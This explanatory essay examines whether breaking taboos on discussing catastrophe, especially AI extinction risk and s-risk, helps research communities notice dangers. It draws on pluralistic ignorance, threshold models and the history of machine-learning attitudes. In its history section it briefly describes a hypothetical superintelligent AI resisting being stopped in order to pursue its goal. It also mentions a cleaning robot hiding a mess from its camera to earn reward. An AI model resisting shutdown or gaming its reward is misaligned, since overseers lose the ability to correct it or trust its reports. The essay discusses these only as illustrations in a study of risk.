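# Breaking taboos on discussing catastrophe in research communities: how it reveals risks, and what it costs

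## What is a taboo in a research community, and why would breaking one reveal risks?

A taboo in a research community is an unwritten norm under which members lose standing for raising a subject, whatever the merits of what they say. People learn it mostly from stories about colleagues who suffered for breaking it. It matters most when the subject is a danger that the community's own work could cause or prevent, because the people best placed to notice the danger then have a reason to keep quiet. Writers on nuclear war, climate change, biological research and artificial intelligence (AI) have all complained of such silences, and some say that ending one led to the discovery of a risk.

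Dawn Drescher opened *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, by asking why so few people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe, give priority to futures full of extreme suffering. In an exchange with a user called TekhneMakre, Drescher wrote that mainstream machine-learning circles probably have a taboo on talking about AI doing harm or becoming uncontrollable. Drescher thought breaking it was good because "it allowed us to become aware of the dangers AI could pose". Breaking a taboo on talking about things worse than death could likewise help people notice that they may be steering toward suffering on an enormous scale.

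### The argument and its analogy

The reasoning in the forum comment is worth spelling out because people reason the same way about many other subjects, though it would be unfair to hold the comment to the standard of a journal article.

1. Machine-learning researchers had a taboo on discussing serious harm from AI.
2. Some people broke it, and as a result people became aware of dangers that they would otherwise have missed, or noticed later.
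3. People who work on AI safety have a taboo on discussing outcomes worse than death, meaning futures that those living in them would reasonably think worse than not existing.
4. The two taboos are alike in whatever made it useful to break the one in machine learning.
5. So breaking the taboo on outcomes worse than death can make people aware of dangers they are now missing.

The comment never states the premise about likeness. It rests on the single word "similarly", and most of the difficulty is there.

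Even if discussing AI escaping human control reveals risks, discussing extreme suffering may not, because the two subjects may differ in two ways. First, there has to be a risk to find. If AI really can escape human control, people who discuss the possibility can look for signs of it in existing systems. Someone could accept that and still doubt that extreme suffering is a realistic prospect, or that anyone can learn much about it yet. Second, people may avoid the two subjects for different reasons. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, reports in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that arguments about AI killing everyone sound like dystopian science fiction, and that many reasonable colleagues therefore also dismiss dangers that Carlini thinks may be only a few years away. Those colleagues seem to be reacting to how the subject sounds. People may avoid extreme suffering more because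 subjects like torture are painful to think about, and in that case assuring them that nobody will laugh would not make them more willing to do so.

The word "us" is also ambiguous. On Drescher's account, the taboo belonged to mainstream machine learning, but the people who became aware of the dangers may have been a different group, on forums like LessWrong, who never had the taboo. If so, the history would show that outsiders can see a risk while insiders keep quiet about it, but it would not show that insiders learned of the risk by breaking their own silence.

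The argument still holds, because it concludes only that talk *can* be helpful, and a loose analogy is enough to support that. It wouldn't even need the analogy if there were a general reason to expect silence to hide dangers.

### Why silence would hide a danger

The best evidence for such a reason comes from sociology. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) drew on interviews in 2002 and 2003 with 41 academics, including microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists and people who study drugs and alcohol. Half of them felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unspoken rules, CBS News reported when the first results came out in 2005.

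One drug and alcohol researcher cited controlled drinking, the idea that some alcoholics might learn to drink moderately instead of abstaining. The researcher said that scientists in other countries study it all the time, but that hardly anyone in the United States does now, because those who tried got bad publicity and lost funding, and some left the field. Interviewees shared such stories as cautionary tales, and the constraint they cited most often was the anticipation of trouble. Once enough of these stories circulate, researchers avoid the topic without anyone having to punish them.

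In a case like this, the community loses the studies that nobody runs and the criticism that other scientists would have made of them. Its members may also lose track of one another's opinions. Young (2024) notes in *Self-censorship, controversy and taboo in psychological science* that psychologists who fear speaking up do not necessarily know what their peers think. Breaking the taboo would let people compare what they have noticed, give someone a reason to fund a proper search, and give critics a definite claim to attack. Open discussion might well reveal that the danger is small. Advocates of breaking taboos should count that as a success, though they rarely seem to have it in mind.

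The interviews have limits as a guide to AI. Only one of the 41 people interviewed was a computer scientist. Kempner and colleagues also point out that people can't tell an interviewer about a question that has never occurred to them, so interviews miss the deepest silences, the ones people don't notice.

### Other reasons for silence

Some scholars define taboo more strictly. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, quotes the Austrian historian of science Ulrike Felt, who describes taboos as "what is unsaid and unspeakable". On that view, a topic that people openly dispute cannot be taboo, and the magazine concludes for this reason that the claim that women prefer part-time work is not one. Drescher's thread would then be evidence against the taboo it describes, since its participants discussed extreme suffering at length. The definition in terms of standing avoids this problem because it allows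 a subject to be ordinary conversation on a forum and an embarrassment at a machine-learning conference. Kempner and colleagues likewise found that what counts as forbidden knowledge varies by specialty and that scientists create and enforce the limits locally.

A taboo differs from a formal ban and from secrecy, which can also keep a subject quiet. A formal ban rests on a text, or at least an agreement, and someone can lift it. Around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists observed a moratorium on some work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and they argued openly about the dangers while it lasted. Secrecy limits who may hear about a subject. When a company treats a research finding as a trade secret, employees can still discuss it freely inside the company without losing face.

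Neglect is harder to tell apart from taboo, because nothing visible happens in either case. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that powerful AI systems with very different aims would still seek some of the same things along the way, their own survival for example. People who readily agree that a subject deserves concern, and do not know one of its basic ideas, look unfamiliar with it more than afraid of it. (An earlier taboo could have left them unfamiliar, of course. The survey cannot settle that.)

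People may also avoid discussing a catastrophe because they have reasons to think it unlikely. They aren't observing a taboo, even if their reasons are bad. When Drescher put the same question to the EA Forum, a site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument, several commenters answered that astronomical suffering is unlikely because it makes up a tiny part of the possible outcomes and nobody powerful is aiming for it. Drescher, who guessed that the chance was between 0.1% and 10%, had an ordinary disagreement with them about probability.

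A subject can be both fairly rejected and taboo. Kempner and colleagues cite David Hess's observation that researchers curious about extrasensory perception learn from "horror stories" that studying it is career suicide. Most scientists would say that their disciplines examined the paranormal and found nothing. Even if that is right, the penalty still falls on anyone who raises the subject, including someone with a good new experiment, so the subject is also taboo.

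### Talking and doing

A taboo on talking about something is also different from a taboo on doing it. Kempner and colleagues' interviewees named Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, as a standard example of what researchers must not do. Methods classes teach the experiments for that reason. In machine learning, by contrast, if Drescher is right, researchers kept building more capable systems but lost standing if they said openly that the systems might do great harm.

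Scientists seem to accept the distinction, at least in principle. Of the 41 interviewees, 36 agreed that a journal editor should reject a paper if its data came from unethical methods, but 37 disagreed that an editor should reject a paper because its results would clash with social norms. Yet most interviewees could name areas of research that they believed people in their field could not or should not pursue.

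Someone can favour breaking a taboo on discussing something in order to strengthen the taboo on doing it. For example, a person who describes a future of mass torture in detail is usually trying to prevent it. Whether the discussion might still weaken the taboo on doing it is a separate and partly empirical question.

### The dangers in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term and defined it to cover all intelligent life originating on Earth. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) deliberately limits its definition to humanity, as the philosopher Toby Ord does. Both definitions cover more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating existential risk and extinction as synonyms, because a collapse of civilisation, a permanent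 loss of human control and the death of every human differ in their causes, what survives and whether recovery is possible.

An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Drescher worries mostly about conflict between powerful AI systems, in which one system might create minds that can suffer, such as emulations of animal brains. One commenter on the EA Forum saw no realistic way for AI to be motivated to produce suffering, but thought human sadists would probably torture digital people for fun.

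Existential risks and s-risks overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that Ord's definition of existential risk includes dystopias as well as extinction, so a lasting dystopia full of misery would be both. But extinction could involve little suffering, and humanity could thrive while vast numbers of other minds are in agony. One participant in the LessWrong thread reported thinking about s-risks only when they are so universal that they amount to existential risks, which excludes that second case. An outcome worse than death is different again, because it depends on what life is like for those who live it. A single prisoner under torture may face such an outcome even when there is no s-risk.

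Some silence about such dangers is defensible. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The clearest example is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Bostrom's list also includes attention hazards, where drawing attention to an already known idea raises the risk, as the EA Forum post *Types of information hazards* explains. A researcher who keeps quiet for these reasons has, or should have, a view about what a particular statement would do, but one who is following a taboo needs no such view. A researcher may cite an information hazard to justify a silence that began as embarrassment, and it can be hard for anyone, including the researcher, to tell which came first.

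The last term, the Overton window, is named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton and means the range of positions that people can state in public without losing credibility. A taboo applies to a subject rather than a position. For example, someone can say that AI will certainly not kill us all and stay inside the window, but a colleague who asks how anyone could be certain has broken the taboo.

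### Three tests

A case counts as a success for breaking a taboo only if it meets three conditions. The community must have avoided the subject, rather than considered it and fairly rejected it. Awareness of the risk must have followed from people talking about it, rather than from new evidence. And someone must have acted differently as a result.

Without the avoidance test, every idea that experts once dismissed and later accepted would count as a broken taboo, and science has many of those. Absences are hard to measure, so the evidence of avoidance will usually be indirect, such as a gap in the written record. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that rigorously develop the case against AI existential risk, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the exceptions, and had to take the arguments it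 examined from the popular media. This is some evidence of avoidance, because a field that had considered the idea and rejected it would normally have published more of its reasons. It is not strong evidence, because scientists seldom bother to refute in print what they consider silly.

Claims about motive are even weaker. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses debates in which six speakers argued that complacency and denial are delaying AI safety. That line of argument includes the charge that researchers censor themselves because the risks are unsettling. Two other speakers attributed fear of AI to fiction and culture. Each side is explaining the other's psychology, and neither explanation is much evidence of who avoided which topics.

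The sequence test guards against crediting discussion with a change that would have happened anyway. Drescher's post mentions GPT-4 and dates from the year OpenAI released it. By then anyone could try a capable language model and start to worry without reading about AI risk. Awareness of a danger can also break the taboo, because raising the danger stops being embarrassing once the evidence is hard to ignore. Someone looking back could easily mistake whether the awareness or the broken taboo came first. A case passes the test only if some people spoke before the evidence was clear and others changed their minds because of what they heard.

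To judge whether the talk had consequences, look for a decision that someone made differently because of it, such as dropping an experiment or adding a safeguard. Drescher's own metaphor is steering, and seeing a cliff doesn't help a driver who keeps going. A field can discuss a danger for years and still build exactly what it would have built otherwise, or it can respond in a way that makes things worse. In the comment, Drescher credits the broken taboo in machine learning with awareness but mentions no such decision.

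## How can a group overlook a danger its members privately see?

Everyone in a research group can worry about the same danger, yet conclude from the others' calm that there is nothing to worry about. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance: most members privately hold a view, but each believes the others do not. Floyd Allport introduced the idea about a century ago, and his student Daniel Katz found an early case in American college fraternities. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts that most white members told Katz they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities. Those who favoured admission wrongly believed they were in the minority, and most members consistently voted to keep these students out.

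### Smoke and embarrassment

In the best-known experiment on the subject, from 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later, they let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups (38%). When a participant sat with two actors instructed to ignore the smoke, one participant in ten reported it. The other nine carried on with their questionnaires. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes Latané and Darley's description: "They coughed, rubbed their eyes, and opened the window".

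The result for the groups of three is worse than it looks, because if each member had been as likely to act as a student sitting alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

The students may have suspected a fire but not wanted to look frightened. Or they may have seen that the others were relaxed and decided that the smoke was harmless, which is closer to what Latané and Darley thought. If members of a research community keep quiet out of embarrassment, they still see the danger and would admit it in an anonymous survey. But if the calm of others has reassured them, a survey would find nothing, because they saw the danger only for a moment and then sincerely stopped believing in it.

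Bystanders are not always passive. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular claims, cites a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. Somebody intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and intervention was most likely where there were the most bystanders. However, a larger crowd can be more likely to include a helper even if each person in it is less likely to help. A street fight is also easier to recognize than smoke from a vent, which might be steam. Dangers from a new technology are usually ambiguous like the smoke, at least early on.

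People in a research community misjudge one another differently in meetings than across the wider field. In a meeting, they are misled by seeing that others stay silent. Confused students in a lecture, for example, don't ask questions because nobody else's hand is up. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes company directors who kept their doubts to themselves, so their firms stuck with failing strategies for longer than the directors individually thought wise.

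Nobody in a large field can know what everyone thinks, so people judge the group's views by its most visible members, who are often the most committed to its distinctive values. A 1972 study at Vassar, a liberal American college, found that students thought their peers were more liberal than they actually were, apparently because the most liberal people on campus were also the most outspoken. A few eminent scientists who ridicule a subject could similarly make their discipline seem more dismissive of it than it is.

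People can underestimate or overestimate how many others share a view. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) found that Americans underestimated this support by nearly half. But *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a 2025 study of 11 countries, found that people in four of them overestimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is mainly human-caused, by 17 percentage points in China. So a researcher who suspects that colleagues are secretly worried may also be wrong.

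### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Yudkowsky noted that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people leave the building for an alarm. He argued that they leave because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

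Yudkowsky argued that no event would make alarm about AGI respectable, because experts could always dispute what an advance meant. When a computer program beat the best human players at Go, for instance, anyone could say that Go was easier than people had thought. Researchers who waited for alarm to become respectable would therefore wait until it was too late.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. This is decent evidence that the panelists publicly expressed more confidence than they could have defended, but it isn't evidence that they were privately alarmed, which pluralistic ignorance about danger would require.

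Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that literal fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and people who were with actors still stayed put. Grace tentatively accepts that the fear of looking scared makes people too reluctant to show caution, but argues that groups mostly escape danger without any single signal. Evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few people accept the embarrassment of raising the problem early, which makes it less embarrassing for the next person. If Grace is right, a taboo delays a community's response without preventing it, and the harm depends on how much time the community has.

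### Saying one thing and thinking another

The students in the smoke-filled room only had to look calm. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) described people who go further and publicly express a preference that differs from their private one, which he calls preference falsification. An individual does this knowingly, while pluralistic ignorance is a mistake that a group makes about itself, often because enough of its members are falsifying their preferences.

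In Kuran's model a person with private preference x chooses a public preference y so as to get the largest total of two benefits:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the benefit to the person's reputation, which grows as more people publicly take the same side. N is the benefit of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. People with strong private convictions therefore resist the crowd longest, and the rest change sides once doing so helps their reputation enough.

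Kuran deliberately leaves out of the model how good or bad the social outcome will be, because one person has so little influence on the outcome that they treat it as given. This assumption is bleak when applied to a dangerous technology, because a researcher could believe that a project might kill millions of people and still consider only reputation and conscience when deciding whether to mention it.

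Kuran built the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. A government that most citizens privately hate can look secure until a small shock leads some of them to speak out. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put it down. Afterwards the hidden grievances became public, and historians could easily explain why the regime had to fall.

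Anyone studying a broken taboo will probably face the same problem. Once worry has become respectable, colleagues will say that they worried all along, and some of them will be changing their account of the past to fit the new opinion. Such recollections are weak evidence of what people thought at the time.

Some intellectuals hide their approval of a theory for fear of ridicule, Timur Kuran told Yascha Mounk in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*. Mounk's example was the still unresolved theory that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Mainstream American publications treated people who believed it as cranks. Then *New York* magazine ran a long article on it, and several other publications followed within weeks. Mounk acknowledges that evidence had been building up in the meantime, so we can't tell how much effect the article had by itself. Kuran added that people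 who took unpopular positions early in the pandemic got little credit later, even from critics who had come to agree with them. If that is typical, people have little personal incentive to speak first, even when they turn out to be right.

### One hundred researchers

How many people follow the first speaker depends on how many others each person needs to hear first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. His example was a riot, but the idea applies just as well to breaking a taboo.

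Suppose 100 researchers all privately worry about a danger, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must raise it before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

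If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the researcher with a threshold of 1, the same person still speaks first, but everyone else needs at least two speakers and there is only one. The other 99 worried people stay silent, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has spoken by time t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already spoken. In the altered group, it stops when 1% have spoken.

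The two groups are almost identical, but an outsider would describe the first as an alarmed field and the second as a sensible field with one crank. This is why Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The group in this example can stay silent even if its members are right about what the others think. All 100 could learn from an anonymous poll that everyone is worried and still wait, if they need the protection of colleagues who have already spoken in public. A poll would probably lower some thresholds, but it wouldn't remove the risk of speaking first.

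Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the model with some randomness in each person's decisions, so that someone just short of their threshold might act anyway. At one of the noise levels they used, a researcher who needs to see two others speak but sees only one has about a 45% chance of speaking in each round. The randomness removed most of the fragility, especially in large groups, and sometimes led someone to speak first in a group where nobody otherwise would have.

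So one missing person probably can't keep a field of thousands quiet for long. A lasting silence needs another explanation, such as many people having high thresholds for speaking up. Speakers may also leave. In Granovetter's simple model, nobody who joins drops out, but some of the Americans who studied controlled drinking left the field, which would have reduced the number of visible dissenters. People also count only the speakers they can see. A hundred forum posts may not encourage a researcher to speak if they look to senior colleagues in their own laboratory.

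### What silence is evidence of

Someone who notices that colleagues never mention a danger has learned something, and how much depends on why they are quiet. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a technique is dangerous, and then observes that nobody in the field has said so. (The figures are invented.)

If colleagues speak freely, silence would be surprising if the danger were real. Say it has a probability of 0.2 if there is a danger and 0.9 if there is none. By Bayes' theorem, the researcher's belief in the danger should fall to

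(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%.

Under a taboo, colleagues would almost certainly be silent either way. Say the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. Then the belief should be

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.19 / 0.982, or about 19%.

Silence under a taboo looks the same as silence among people who are free to speak. A researcher who mistakes the first for the second lowers their estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to 5%, when the evidence justifies hardly any change. Someone who can't tell whether there is a taboo, and thinks it as likely as not, should end up at about 13%.

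The mistake can also spread. A researcher who has wrongly arrived at an estimate of 5% may honestly report it, and the next person may take it as an independent expert opinion that the danger is small.

With the same figures, a colleague who speaks up despite the taboo should raise a listener's estimate of the danger's probability from 20% to about 56%, not far below the 67% that would be right if everyone spoke freely. In practice, people may assume that anyone who breaks a taboo is a crank and give the warning far less weight.

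*Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) discusses a mistake related to misreading silence, that of trusting a consensus whose members have influenced one another. In earlier experiments, informants each drew a ball from an urn and guessed which colour was more common inside. Participants trusted a unanimous guess just as much when the informants had heard each other's guesses as when each had guessed in private.

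Richardson and colleagues suspected that an urn gives people no reason to think about social pressure, so they used a team of five engineers who vote in turn on a model aeroplane, and sometimes described one engineer as very popular. Their results suggest that people realise status and speaking order can lead others to say things they don't think, and that people trust a public consensus to the extent that they believe it is sincere. But the pressure in this experiment was easy to see. When a taboo works through cautionary tales and people's expectation of trouble, an outsider or a new student may not see any pressure.

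### Thoughts that people refuse to have

Unlike the people discussed so far, some people are unwilling even to think about a danger. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied such cases in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They define a forbidden base rate as a statistical generalisation that a good statistician would use without hesitation but that deeply offends a religious or political community. Their example is differences in crime rates between racial groups. In their experiments, the participants most committed to racial equality were the least likely to use such figures and the angriest at people who did. Participants who used them by accident then tried to show that they were fair-minded.

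Another of their experiments is closer to the study of catastrophe. They told 228 participants about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. The administrator who quickly chose to save the boy scored 1.51 on a seven-point scale of outrage, while one who made the same choice after long, difficult thought scored 3.43. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, participants preferred the administrator who took time over it. They objected to weighing a life against money, even when the administrator chose to save the boy.

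These experiments suggest that people can take offence at careful analysis itself. A researcher who spends months working out how many deaths would justify halting a profitable technology might attract more disapproval than one who immediately says that lives can't be priced. However, the participants weren't judging scientists, and a statistic about race offends for reasons that don't apply to a forecast of disaster.

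The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Problem, No Solution Taboo?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that a similar norm applies to describing problems. He had previously noticed that people accept talk about the consequences of failing to solve a problem only if it is meant to scare others into trying harder. Hanson had also written a book about a future in which robots take over most work and humans lose their wages. When he told an audience that he was simply describing the situation, and that this might help others to solve it, several people still objected. He concluded that it may be taboo "to merely describe a problem without recommending a solution", because neutral analysis seems cold and uncaring.

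This rests on one author's impression of how people received his own book, and some of them may just have disliked it. But if the norm is common, the dangers nobody knows how to prevent will be the hardest to raise, even though somebody usually has to describe a problem in detail before anyone else can solve it.

Silence may also do more damage the longer it lasts. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's later book, explains that "unthinkable" ideas can eventually become "unthought". People who never hear a worry expressed may never have it themselves. Once no one in the group privately sees the danger, assuring members that it is safe to speak won't bring it to light.

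### How much do scientists hold back?

Kempner and colleagues interviewed too few people to show how common self-censorship is, but surveys reach more. *Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists* (2023), by the psychologist Cory Clark and colleagues, cites a survey of American university teachers in which 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The figure rises to 91% if it includes everyone at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, though a standard that loose must also count a lot of ordinary tact.

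In a later survey of psychology professors in the United States, Clark and colleagues asked about ten conclusions that might be taboo. Professors who were more confident that these conclusions were true also reported more self-censorship, so the field would look more opposed to the conclusions than it was. Almost all worried about social penalties for stating their own views, although most opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions. This is close to what pluralistic ignorance predicts. But the conclusions were contentious mainly because of what they implied about groups of people, and professors who hide a view about sex differences might talk freely about a danger.

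Many studies have also tested whether people fall silent when they think they are outnumbered. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe their view is losing ground stop expressing it, which makes it look rarer still and silences more of them. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) combined 66 studies of political opinion and found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between how much support people perceived for their opinion and how willing they were to express it. That accounts for about 1% of the variation, so whether people speak must depend mostly on other things. The link was stronger when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched them directly. Colleagues who review one another's papers and grant applications may be more like neighbours than strangers, but Matthes and colleagues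 didn't test that, and the evidence doesn't justify assuming that feeling outnumbered is enough to silence a profession.

### What a taboo keeps out

Most alarming ideas are wrong, and a community that examined all of them would have little time for anything else. Tetlock and colleagues point out that refusing to consider something can be a principled choice. American courts, for example, exclude some evidence that would help a jury reach the right verdict, because they value fair procedure as well as accuracy.

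In the Bayesian example, whose figures are invented, the taboo does far more harm than good. Of 100 suspected dangers, 20 are real. If people speak freely, the community learns of 16 real dangers and has to deal with 8 false alarms. Under the taboo, it learns of one real danger and has to deal with roughly one false alarm. The taboo therefore prevents about 7 false alarms but hides 15 real dangers that the community would otherwise have learned of.

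But suppose that only one suspected danger in 1,000 is real. Free discussion of all 1,000 would then produce about 100 false alarms. The taboo would prevent 90 of them, but it would also cut the chance that the community hears about the one real danger from 80% to 5%. If that danger would destroy a year's work at a few laboratories, the taboo is probably worth having. If it could kill everyone, 90 wasted investigations seem worth accepting for the better chance of hearing about it.

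Even where it is worth filtering warnings, a taboo is a poor way to do it, because it penalizes people as much for a sound warning as for a silly one. A referee who reads the argument can at least tell the difference.

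## Did a taboo delay machine-learning researchers' attention to extinction risk?

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent computers. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway series of them. They were sceptical of such an explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes their advice that the field tell outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

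Fourteen years later, some of the best-known AI researchers in the world signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. On Drescher's account, a taboo held the field back until people broke it. The panel doesn't fit this account well, because it read the literature and reported its doubts instead of avoiding the subject. It also included people who were worried. Scott Alexander noted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that the panel's discussion of long-term control was chaired by David McAllester, who thought that machines able to build smarter versions of themselves would be "incredibly dangerous".

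But a panel is a formal occasion, and a taboo is more likely to show in how people treat a junior colleague who brings the subject up over drinks.

### A student in Montreal

David Krueger believes he was the second person ever to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction. In a memoir published in 2026, he describes arriving at the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that now underlies almost all advanced AI. He expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about extinction, and he found that mostly they hadn't thought about it.

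One evening, one of Krueger's labmates asked the others at the table what would happen after someone built superhuman AI. Krueger replied that it would eat the earth, and that what came after that was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and they seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

The reaction fits both explanations, since a taboo would explain the look and neglect would explain the surprise. Somebody else had asked the question, so superhuman AI was an acceptable topic over drinks. Krueger lost a little standing for the evening by giving a serious and grim answer.

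After newspapers began to report warnings about AI, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, said that people read too much science fiction. He played down the concerns on Radio Canada and posted the interview to the research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In conversation around that time, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

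Krueger recalls that in those years almost everyone he spoke to about the risk mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. This is one participant's account, and he wrote it as a campaigner who thinks events have proved him right. The email he reproduces from the time is better evidence than the rest, because it shows he was already worried then. It also counts somewhat against a strict taboo, since a master's student contradicted his supervisor in front of the whole group and the supervisor answered him eleven times.

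Alexander quotes two other researchers whose remarks suggest the same social risk. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. He described saying so as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", to which he hoped he belonged. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Russell's remark is the closest the record comes to direct testimony of pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers, but it is second-hand and names nobody.

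### How the subject opened

Russell began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, on a panel at a major AI conference. In April 2014 he published a newspaper article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. According to Krueger, deep-learning researchers dismissed Russell, despite his eminence, as a representative of an older style of AI that their own methods were replacing. In terms of Granovetter's model, he wasn't one of the people whose example mattered to them, so his speaking out didn't make it much safer for them to do the same.

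Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) summarises the ideas it brought together. An AI system could combine any level of intelligence with any goal, however trivial. Almost any goal would lead it to protect itself and gather resources, a tendency called instrumental convergence. So a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the planet into a paperclip factory and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't obviously help, because the system can never be certain it has counted correctly and could keep building machinery to check.

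Krueger remembers that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. He thinks the book was useful anyway, because researchers who had been happy to ignore the subject now had to defend themselves in public.

Vincent Conitzer, an AI professor, described researchers' annoyance with Bostrom in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). He had attended the AAAI's conference in Phoenix that February, where Bostrom spoke. Most researchers were indifferent and went back to work, but several complained on social media that the invitation had given Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others called for open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse his ideas. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughter when he observed that the talk contained no data, though he conceded that the problem didn't allow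 for any.

The complaint about credibility is the best evidence of a taboo in these years. The people who complained objected to Bostrom having a platform, which is different from saying he was wrong. But Drescher describes the taboo too broadly, as one on talking about AI doing harm or becoming uncontrollable. Conitzer says that AI researchers were fairly comfortable discussing autonomous weapons and mass unemployment, both serious harms, but avoided discussing superintelligence.

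AI risk became respectable partly because people stopped mentioning extinction. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind, a leading AI company, signed the letter, which did not mention extinction. Krueger complained on the mailing list that the accompanying list of research priorities lacked urgency, and guessed that it had been toned down to win wider support.

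In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues went further in the same direction. They described accidents that a cleaning robot might cause, such as knocking over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or hiding a mess from its own camera to earn its reward. They said that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Around this time, a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety.

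Krueger says people began to respond differently in 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and told him about their own work on computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs it would be rude to question. By then, at least in his experience, the penalty for raising the subject had mostly gone, but researchers still weren't interested, so a taboo can't have been the only thing keeping them away.

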